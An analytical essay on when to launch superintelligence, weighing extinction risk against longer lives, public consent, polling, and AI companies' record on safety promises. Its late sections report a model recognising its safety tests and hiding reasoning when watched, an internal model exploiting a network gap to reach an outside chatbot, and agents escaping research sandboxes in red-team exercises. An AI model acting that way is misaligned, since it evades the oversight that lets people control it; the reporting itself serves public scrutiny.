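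Whether someone counts future lives matters most when safety work is slow. If safety improves by 2% a year, someone who considers only people alive now should launch immediately, while someone who counts all future lives should wait about a century, even if they agree on every fact about AI. If the risk started at 10% and safety improved by 10% a year, the first person would again launch at once and the second would wait 23 years.

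Bostrom himself made the impersonal case for patience in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", arguing that even very long delays in developing technology could be worthwhile if they made existential catastrophe less likely. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the numbers. Bostrom estimated that a civilisation that spread through space could support far more than 10^23 human lives. On that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by just one in a billion would save at least 10^14 lives on average, more than 10,000 times the number of people alive today.

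The essay objects that Bostrom's argument was about events that would permanently eliminate all intelligent life, such as a huge asteroid strike. A superintelligence that killed everyone would itself survive and might settle the galaxy. This weakens Bostrom's argument for anyone who thinks such a future would be nearly as good as a human one, but not for people who value the survival of humanity in particular or who doubt that the machines would be conscious.

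*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) also compares the danger of launching superintelligence with the background risk. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The simplified formula gives an acceptable risk of that size when the background risk is 0.5% a year. Binder also warns that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks. If such people ran an AI company, they might launch sooner when safety techniques improved, and the techniques would then protect future generations less than their inventors hoped.

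Patience is attractive on the impersonal view only if humanity will still be able to build superintelligence later. With a constant background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. Someone who hopes humanity will last millions of years could reasonably prefer even a 40% risk now to never launching superintelligence. The two views therefore disagree much more about a long delay than about a permanent ban, which could be a terrible loss on either view.

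### Wealth or longer lives

Jones begins with a simple model of an AI that makes people richer without extending their lives. Running it raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the long-run rate of economic growth in the United States, but each year also carries a small chance of extinction. Society has to decide how long to run it.

How much risk is justified depends on what a year of life is worth. Economists estimate this from how much people value reducing their risk of death, and a typical American figure is about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. If running the AI carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, the expected loss is equivalent to 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. If the chance is 2%, the loss is 12%, and society should switch the AI off immediately.

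With a 1% yearly chance of extinction, society should run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. At that point, the expected loss from running it for another year equals the gain. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma (higher means faster).

| Gamma | Time to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
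|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

When gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich they are. When gamma is 2 or 3, well-being approaches a ceiling, so even infinite wealth could add only a limited amount. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden 2024), a summary of Jones's work for non-economists, explains that if there were no ceiling, an AI certain to produce infinite growth would bring an infinite benefit, and almost any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking. Jones finds that the acceptable risk stays low when there is a ceiling.

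Jones describes his extinction risk figures as completely made up, and he chose 10% growth to be generous to AI. His results are very sensitive to both. If AI raised consumption by only 5% a year, even a 1% yearly chance of extinction would be too high. The model can't determine whether a real company should build its next system, but it shows that wealth is a weak reason for people in rich countries to risk extinction. Poorer people gain more from each extra dollar, so they could reasonably accept a larger risk.

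The acceptable risk rises sharply if AI also saves lives. In slides from November, Jones (2025) calculates that even with a gamma of 3, people should accept a 25% risk of extinction to cut death rates in half. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption, and rich people want more years to enjoy what they already have. Jones, like Bostrom, considers a person's total risk of death, whether from cancer, AI or something else.

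Although their most quoted numbers differ, Jones and Bostrom both find that longer lives could justify a large risk to people alive today. Without longer lives, the acceptable risk in Jones's models is a few percent or less for anyone whose gamma is 2 or more. A company that wants to justify a larger risk by its benefits needs good evidence that superintelligence would greatly extend life. AI's results so far in cancer screening and mathematics do not provide that evidence.

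Society can also spend money to reduce the risk. Jones asks how much it should spend, and notes that during the Covid pandemic it in effect spent 4% of GDP to reduce a risk of death.

### Killing 97% to benefit 3%

Bostrom's launch-or-never rule depends only on average life expectancy, so it doesn't distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom notes that the risk in his models can stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. If killing 97% of people gave the other 3% lives of 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. The rule would favour this, though almost everyone would consider it monstrous.

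For anyone who cares even a little about future generations, Bostrom's gamble is worse than this massacre, because the massacre's survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody alive.

He replies that the rule only shows when a launch would increase life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The rule leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years, though his later models include some of what it leaves out. He also suggests that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. A lottery would also give some people enormously long lives and kill others.

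This is a good defence of the simple rule, but the later models have a milder version of the same problem. In the worked example, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to 20%. On average, that is equivalent to killing one person in five so that the others can live much longer. A developer can also take little comfort from the difference between killing people and allowing progress, because the developer would be building the system that might kill people.

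The models also assume that a failed launch kills people. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter argued that a few powerful people might instead use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If some outcomes are worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower than Bostrom's figures suggest. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher chance of misalignment than the figures suggest.

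### What people want besides longer lives

Bostrom's models count only the length and quality of each person's life, but most people care about other things too. In the forum discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view could include these wishes, since the people who have them already exist.

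Bostrom replies that grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, so he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. He also suggests that AI might help people understand a world whose technology already baffles most of them. He agrees that a wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis, which the paper does not attempt.

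That wish could change the results substantially. Another commenter recalculated Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect future generations. With a 20% initial risk and safety improving by 10% a year, the best delay before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years. People who waited that long would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would have fallen to about 6%. In this example, even modest concern for future generations removes most of the case for hurrying.

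It isn't clear how much people care about future generations. One commenter cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest way. Bostrom argues that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend far more on present comforts than on nuclear waste or the climate. But people who care less about future people may still care about them somewhat. A commenter suggested that practically any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone already alive had a happy life.

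The same commenter objected that, under the person-affecting rule, every earlier generation should have risked extinction for a small chance of immortality. If four generations in a row had each accepted a 20% risk, humanity would have had a 41% chance of surviving. A defender of the rule could answer that earlier generations had no realistic way to become immortal, and that successfully launching superintelligence would remove the reason to gamble again. This answer works only if superintelligence would in fact extend lives that much. Each generation would also have an incentive to believe that its own gamble was the exception.

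Bostrom thinks the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible ethical theory, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. Because he does not claim that this view is the right one, his 2003 and 2026 papers can reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other. He also says that working out the trade-offs does not settle who should make the decision.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

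The surgery analogy is less persuasive if the patient could take a safer medicine instead. Bostrom acknowledges that an effective treatment for ageing could push the best launch date back considerably. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, most of them could expect to live through a 50-year delay. Their risk of dying during that delay would be no higher than the risk they now face in less than 10 years.

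The effect is smaller in his models when people discount the future heavily. In the scenario where AGI is already available and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if yearly death rates immediately fall to the level he expects after a successful launch. If he also halves the discount rate to 1.5%, the best pause is almost 15 years.

One critic in the forum discussion complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. The omission matters because the case for hurrying depends on how many people would die during the delay. In the simplified example, cutting the yearly death rate from 2.5% to 0.5% would lengthen the best delay from 7 years to 21, even for someone who cares only about people alive now.

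Bostrom replied that he would welcome better longevity medicine because it could make a longer wait worthwhile, but that progress has been slow. Other commenters suggested preserving people at very low temperatures when they die, in the hope that later doctors could revive them. Bostrom thinks there is some chance that the existing technology works, but very few people have chosen it, and he considers the social obstacles formidable.

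He also thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, and sees this as another reason to pause as late as possible, when the available AI would be most useful. Aguirre, who would rely on specialised tools, would instead conclude that if such tools substantially reduced death rates, people alive today would have much less to lose from a long wait.

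## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf

A surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still needs the patient's permission. Doctors used to decide for their patients, often assuming they knew best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how 20th-century medicine put patients in charge of their own care, and examines why their consent should be necessary even when requiring it harms their health. If building superintelligence resembles risky surgery, as Bostrom says, a favourable calculation gives people a reason to agree to it, but their permission is still needed.

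The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complained in 2026 that Bostrom's paper "says not a word about consent", and thought this suggested "a shockingly elitist mindset". This is a little unfair, since Bostrom deliberately leaves open who should decide. But a developer who used Bostrom's results to justify a launch would still need to show that it had the right to accept the risk on everyone's behalf.

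### The taxi at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so the passenger naturally says no.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk from the new model, far more was at stake, and Altman had not asked the eight billion people he might be putting in danger. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

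A powerful AI system might do far more good than saving someone five minutes. A passenger taking a dying child to hospital, for example, might tell the driver to jump. The story therefore cannot show that building advanced AI is a bad gamble, only that the choice belongs to the passengers, even when they have a good reason to hurry.

### A risk limit for each release

The computer scientist Aaronson wrote the blog post *Should GPT exist?* in 2023 while working with OpenAI. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

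Häggström declines to say exactly how much risk would be acceptable, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He does not treat that figure as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to one model at a time. If Altman considered a 2% risk acceptable for GPT-5, he would presumably accept it again for GPT-6, and other companies could do the same for theirs. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 10 releases is 0.98^10, or about 82%, and the chance of surviving 35 is about 49%. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, developers would have to limit the risk of each one to about 0.06%, or roughly 1 in 1,700.

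The risks may not be independent. If the 2% mostly reflects doubt about whether a kind of model is dangerous at all, then once developers have safely released one such model, the next similar one adds little risk. But companies usually release a new model because it can do more than the last one, which brings back some of the doubt. The total risk is then lower than Häggström's arithmetic suggests but still well above 2%.

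Aaronson's definition concerns a single bargain for all of humanity, so his 2% is better understood as a total risk allowance that all developers share. No company can set that allowance or stop its rivals from using it up. Even people who agree on an acceptable risk therefore need a way to decide together who may take how much of it.

### Why informed consent does not work for billions of people

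Häggström describes a problem with asking everyone for permission, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson raised about large engineering projects. If every affected person has a veto, one person can stop any project, but without vetoes some people will face the risk without having agreed to it. Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the second arrangement informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

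If each of the world's eight billion people had a veto over launching a superintelligence, someone would certainly use it. Even if only one person in a hundred million refused, there would be 80 refusals. Medicine avoids this problem because one patient's refusal doesn't prevent another's treatment, but nobody can launch a superintelligence only for the people who want one.

Hansson also objects that informed consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help develop the alternatives. A vote on whether to launch a particular superintelligence would come too late for anyone who would have preferred Aguirre's specialised tools or a slower programme.

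Häggström accepts that the medical idea of consent does not fit, and he agrees that giving everyone a veto would have stopped the technological progress that made people rich. But he argues that companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent" before they go ahead. In 2026 he suggested that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. A majority would still impose the risk on everyone who voted against it, but those people would have had a chance to persuade the others.

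Medicine also makes an exception for emergencies, when a doctor can treat an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, on the assumption that the patient would agree. Some people who expect a catastrophe argue similarly that whoever can prevent it must act, because no institution will do so in time. This argument could excuse someone who shut down a dangerous AI system without permission. It is a poor excuse for building one, because the public, unlike the unconscious patient, can be asked, and building the system creates much of the danger. A developer could appeal to the emergency exception only if someone else were about to complete a more dangerous system.

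### What elections, votes and treaties could authorise

OpenAI agrees that society should set the limits for superintelligence, but society needs a procedure for doing so, and elections are the most familiar one. Engin and colleagues consider the state the only institution that currently has access to a democratic mandate, constitutional accountability and legal continuity together. Häggström wants AI risk to be central to election campaigns and voters to be well informed about it, but in 2025 he saw neither condition met.

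AI has since become an election issue. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that the data centres behind AI projects featured prominently in major races before the American midterms. But winning an election by opposing a data centre doesn't give a candidate a mandate to decide on the risk of extinction. Campaigners may also have little reason to discuss that risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that when messages about AI were tested on 1,063 people, those about risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The test took place before the incidents of July 2026, so the results might be different now.

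An elected government can reasonably claim authority to license AI, delay it, or accept ordinary risks from it, because voters who dislike the results can choose another government. No voters would be left to do this after human extinction, so winning a general election gives a government only weak authority to risk it.

**Referendums** would let people vote on AI separately from taxes and schools. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, a South African column from February 2026, argues that there is a compelling need for one on technologies that affect all of humanity. A referendum could authorise something specific, such as lifting a ban on superintelligence under stated conditions. It would bind only the country that held it, and its result could depend heavily on the wording. Häggström's worldwide majority would require a vote in every large country, including those whose governments do not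 allow free votes.

**Citizens' assemblies** handle the information problem better. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, and the members hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which rules that members of the public had deliberated over guided AI systems as effectively as rules written by experts. This suggests that ordinary people can contribute to fairly detailed decisions about AI. An assembly could recommend an acceptable level of risk or draft the question for a referendum. But other citizens did not elect its members and cannot dismiss them, so a parliament or a popular vote would have to approve its advice before it counted as permission.

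**International agreements** can cover people in many countries. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI because of the danger it poses. But a treaty represents only the people whose governments join it, and only as well as those governments do. The United States and China, the first members of the council that MIRI proposes, have about a fifth of the world's population. They could properly agree to restrain their own developers, but if they agreed to launch a superintelligence, they would be accepting the risk for the other four-fifths as well.

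### Authority that people can take back

Democracies already give power to unelected officials, such as central bankers and constitutional judges. Rost explains that this works because legislatures can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. Some philosophers go further and base authority on a fiduciary relationship, like the one between a trustee and a beneficiary. On this theory, people need not have chosen the person who acts for them, but that person must serve their interests, and they must be able to end the arrangement.

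The fiduciary theory is the most favourable one for a company that appointed itself a steward. Rost is mainly concerned with a superintelligence that governs people, but the same conditions can apply to the companies that might build it. A regulator can withdraw a chatbot that turns out to be harmful, but nobody could withdraw a superintelligence that had escaped human control. A steward without a mandate could therefore claim authority for steps that other people can reverse, but not for building a superintelligence that might escape control.

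Rost also discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if they never use it. By this standard, a company that could launch superintelligence whenever it liked would already wrong everyone else, however careful it was. Under the fiduciary theory, the company must behave well and remain removable, and Pettit's theory adds that the public must share control over the company.

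### What people say when pollsters ask them

Polls cannot authorise anything, but they give some idea of whether people would consent if asked. The newest American results come from the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, gives results that the firm Public First collected in six countries for Politico. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) contains the survey that the Future of Life Institute published with its statement against superintelligence.

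The psychologist Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports survey results on how much risk Australians would accept. The Lowy Institute's survey, *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), reports how Australians weigh the technology's overall risks against its benefits. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analyse provisional answers from the World Values Survey, which covers a wider range of countries.

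| Source | People asked | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | US adults, autumn 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Irtafax | More than 2,000 in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the US, September 2026 | Is AI good enough already, so that developers should pause to reduce risk, or should they continue for significant benefits? | 45% to 51% pause, 31% to 40% continue |
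| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI, if at all? | 64% never or only once it is shown to be safe, 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| Noetel | 933 Australians, 2025 | Would you accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer? | Half would not |
| Lowy Institute | Australians, 2026 | Do AI's potential benefits to society outweigh its risks, or the reverse? | 64% risks, 34% benefits |
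| Flanders and Nungsari | 40,960 people in 24 national samples | Is AI good or bad for humanity? | 49% to 62% favourable, depending on people's wider values |

Slowing down is more popular than pausing, and very few people want to stop completely. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the six-country poll, says a majority wants a pause, but the share was 51% in Britain and only 45% in Germany. In every country, supporters of a pause still outnumbered those who wanted to continue. The question combined a pause with the claim that AI is already good enough, which may have put off people who want better AI but fear the risk.

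CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults that September. Most wanted development to slow down, yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both could happen only if China slowed down too. People elsewhere seem more willing to let their country fall behind. According to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026), a Hungarian report on the Politico poll, 53% of Britons and Canadians would accept this in return for safety.

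The 64% in Bryson Gillette's survey includes two groups with different views on consent. About 30% of all respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, so even a proof of safety might not change their minds. The other 34% would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Before answering, everyone read a description that included scientific discoveries far beyond human ability and a warning that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only weeks.

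Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute overstated opposition when he said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He based this on the finding that only 5% supported the present unregulated approach, but 16% would let companies proceed under normal business conditions or faster, and another 16% had no clear position. Opposition still seems to be lasting. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported in 2023 that 63% of 1,118 Americans wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.

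Noetel's survey is the most useful one for judging Bostrom's calculations. Bostrom's simplest rule would allow a 33% risk of killing everyone to add 20 years to the average life. Half of the Australians surveyed refused a 1% risk for the same 20 years plus a solution to climate change. 80% would support a ten-year delay that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. In the simplified model that considers only people alive now, about 22% of them would die during those ten years. If a successful launch would have given them very long lives, the delay is a bad trade for a reduction in risk of 4.5 percentage points.

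The Australians surveyed may have cared about future generations, doubted that they would get the benefits, or overlooked the people who would die waiting. The survey results don't show which of these reasons explain their answers. But when many people refuse a far smaller risk, a company can hardly claim that they would consent to a gamble because it benefits them in a model.

The polls on pausing and acceptable risk come from seven rich Western countries, which together have less than a tenth of the world's population. Flanders and Nungsari's results are a reason not to assume that everyone else agrees. Flanders and Nungsari also cite evidence that people in many emerging economies trust and accept AI more than people in advanced ones. But people can view AI favourably and still refuse to risk extinction for it, and the World Values Survey question does not mention that risk.

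### Whether the public knows enough to decide

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Politico that fear of AI is growing faster than experience with it. Magyar Nemzet reports that about a third of the people in the six-country poll had used AI software extremely rarely or never. If their fears come mainly from alarming news stories, their refusal might not be well informed.

The American evidence is mixed, with more worry among people who know more about AI's abilities and less among those who use it often or work in it. Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. However, people who used AI every day were among the most likely to support unrestricted development, and support was highest among people who worked in AI, at 52%.

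The people who build AI may also have unusual values. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many of them are utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, and that some might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AI systems. They can tell the public how likely a catastrophe is, but that knowledge doesn't make the risk any more acceptable to people with other values. Thinking otherwise would be an example of what the philosopher David Estlund, as Rost describes, calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the assumption that knowing best gives someone the right to rule.

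### Not building also imposes risks

People who want to build superintelligence can reply that a ban also imposes risks without consent. Suppose a cancer patient would gladly accept a 20% risk in return for a cure. If the ban lasts ten years, the patient will probably die without having agreed to wait, even if most voters supported the ban.

This reply is most persuasive against a law that stops everyone from building. A company that chooses not to build fails to provide a benefit, which people usually consider less serious than putting others in danger. A government that enforces a ban prevents willing people from helping one another, so it owes the patient a justification. It could say that the patient's gamble, unlike trying an experimental drug, would also endanger billions of people who don't want to take that risk.

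The reply also shows why consent cannot mean waiting until everyone agrees. Building and waiting both affect everyone, and some people will object to either. This is a good argument against individual vetoes, but it doesn't give companies the right to decide themselves. If anything, the patient's claim strengthens the case for a public decision, in which the people harmed by delay could be heard.

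*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that it is an open question whether general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run, so nobody should assume that creating more of it is desirable. The paper puts the burden of proof on supporters of AGI, much as Häggström and the advocates of affirmative safety put it on developers, but it does not call for a ban. The patient's objection is a reason to let developers try to meet that burden, and to answer them within a reasonable time.

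### Whether earlier technologies had permission

Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power, cars and the internet, which all caused enormous upheaval. Nobody held a worldwide vote on any of them. He adds that once people have seen what AI can do, anyone who wants to take it away also needs the right to do so.

He supports this with the history of nuclear power. Activists in the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were protecting the world, but he thinks they made it more dependent on fossil fuels and so helped cause climate change. The example shows that a cautious majority can make a very harmful mistake. Later governments could begin to correct this one by building reactors or other sources of clean energy.

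People gradually gave a kind of consent to most of Aaronson's technologies by changing the rules as they learned. For example, they introduced speed limits, driving tests and insurance after finding out what cars did to pedestrians. The same process could work for many uses of AI, but the demand for prior consent is strongest for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

The first nuclear explosion is a closer precedent. Häggström recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought this very unlikely, but their report called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test in July 1945 without asking the rest of humanity. Häggström notices similar language in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which said the model was probably not yet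 able to copy itself and gather resources, and that researchers needed to study the risks further.

Neither decision led to disaster, which is evidence about the atmosphere and GPT-4 but does not show that the people in charge were entitled to take the risk. The physicists could at least say that they were working in secret during a world war, whereas AI companies announce their plans publicly and have had years to ask for the public's consent.

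### People nobody can ask

If consent had to include future generations, nobody could permit anything that affected the distant future, even a ban on AI. Other people therefore have to judge what would be good for future generations, as parents and guardians do for small children.

If humanity survives, future people will have to live with whatever AI system the present generation leaves them. They could complain about a permanent dictatorship, or about an earlier generation that banned useful medicine for no good reason. A representative could speak for them on those questions without claiming that they have a right to be born. People who hold a strict person-affecting view may think there is nothing to judge, because someone who never exists cannot complain of being deprived of life, but these complaints would come from people who do exist.

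A guardian deciding for a child has stricter duties than an adult deciding for themselves. An adult may bet their own savings on a risky company, but a guardian who did the same with a child's inheritance would have to answer for it, especially if the guardian owned shares in the company. Anyone who claims to accept the risk of superintelligence for future generations is in a similar position. Developers who expect to become rich from building it are the least suitable people to decide for those generations. Living voters also have a conflict of interest, since they would live longer while their descendants might lose everything. Even a solid majority of the world's population could therefore not be completely impartial.

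## Whether developers have kept promises that cost them

The public has not given AI companies permission to risk a catastrophe, so for now its safety depends partly on how far the companies will hold back at their own expense. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models and paused training in 2026, which their defenders can cite as evidence of restraint, but critics can point to promises the companies rewrote as they became expensive to keep.

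A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first, so changes to the rules matter as much as whether the company follows them. How much a company sacrifices is also a poor guide to how much the sacrifice improves safety.

### What became of OpenAI's structure

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they did not want investors to control AGI. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, traces what the company promised next. By 2019 OpenAI had raised $130.5 million in donations but decided it needed billions. It created a for-profit subsidiary, capped what investors could earn from it, and assigned everything above the cap to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and only a minority of directors could own a stake in the subsidiary. Altman told Congress in 2023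 that this unusual structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission.

OpenAI kept its profit cap until investors asked for its removal. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI restructured. The restructured company has no cap. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it, Microsoft owns 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest.

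In 2019, OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create far more value than it would owe its investors and staff. Under its old cap on returns, OpenAI's nonprofit would have received nearly all of that gain, but its share is now about a quarter. The cap would have cost investors money only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, and OpenAI gave it up when that began to look likely.

Nonprofit control has survived in a weaker form. Gioino describes the Foundation as having given up 74% of its control, but choosing directors is a separate power from owning shares, and the Foundation kept the right to appoint the new company's board. *Not for Private Gain* opposed an earlier plan that would have ended nonprofit control altogether. Its main legal argument, which still matters, is that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could make a charity's directors put the public first.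 Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must also consider shareholders' returns, and only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance those returns against the public's interest.

The new mission statement is weaker evidence against OpenAI than the end of the cap. In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, the company said it would build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, it dropped both the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, wrote that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission didn't mention it. OpenAI replied that the new wording served the same goal. The new wording also closely matches OpenAI's articles of incorporation and its 2018 Charter, neither of which used "safely" in stating the mission.

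Independent audits have become common, but they do not control whether a model is released. In its 2023 plan, OpenAI wrote that it was important for companies like itself to submit to such audits before releasing new systems. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes how OpenAI released Astra, a model with exceptional hacking ability, after testers told the company that they could not tell whether it was safe. Astra had recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading. OpenAI did not break its word, because it had never promised in the 2023 plan to wait for an auditor's approval, but the public got less protection than the plan seemed to offer.

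The most demanding promise was in the Charter, which said that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published in April 2026, does not repeat the promise. In it, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. A company can collaborate in this way while still competing to build AGI, which the Charter would have required OpenAI to stop doing.

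Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain in his statement what happened to this principle. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes a broader shift from the Charter's focus on long-term risk to questions of prosperity and political power.

In 2025 OpenAI also revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The Charter, by contrast, had treated a late race as a reason to stop competing. OpenAI can reasonably reply that strict rules achieve little if customers move to a careless rival, but it would then be conceding that its safety standards depend on its competitors'.

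### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 looks better than its record on promises. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave details in August. The company was responding to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

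OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the largest planned run was still on hold and that the new security work had caused significant costs and delays to research. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

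OpenAI was in a weak financial position when it paused frontier model training for two weeks. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese business report, puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were disappointed. The company therefore had strong reasons not to slow down, which makes the pause more credible as a sacrifice. However, Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said that the pause would affect only later ones.

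The next pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September, an internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and used the gap to query an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began a review three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown that staff expected did not happen.

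OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents discovered previously unknown flaws and could reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

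These pauses produced concrete security work, but they are only a moderate test of restraint. OpenAI stopped after its systems had escaped their limits, when another escape could have brought more lawsuits and further damage to its reputation. Any company might pause to fix a dangerous machine, so a better test is whether it holds back a product it could sell. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI did this in September, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December.

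### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first responsible scaling policy, in September 2023, Anthropic made a promise much like the one in OpenAI's Charter. It would pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals were doing. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for such models so that they no longer had to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders.

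The third version of the policy, in February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise to pause. It separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of other companies from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful companies, which is also its reason for building frontier models. Almost any company could use the same argument to excuse dropping almost any promise that put it at a disadvantage.

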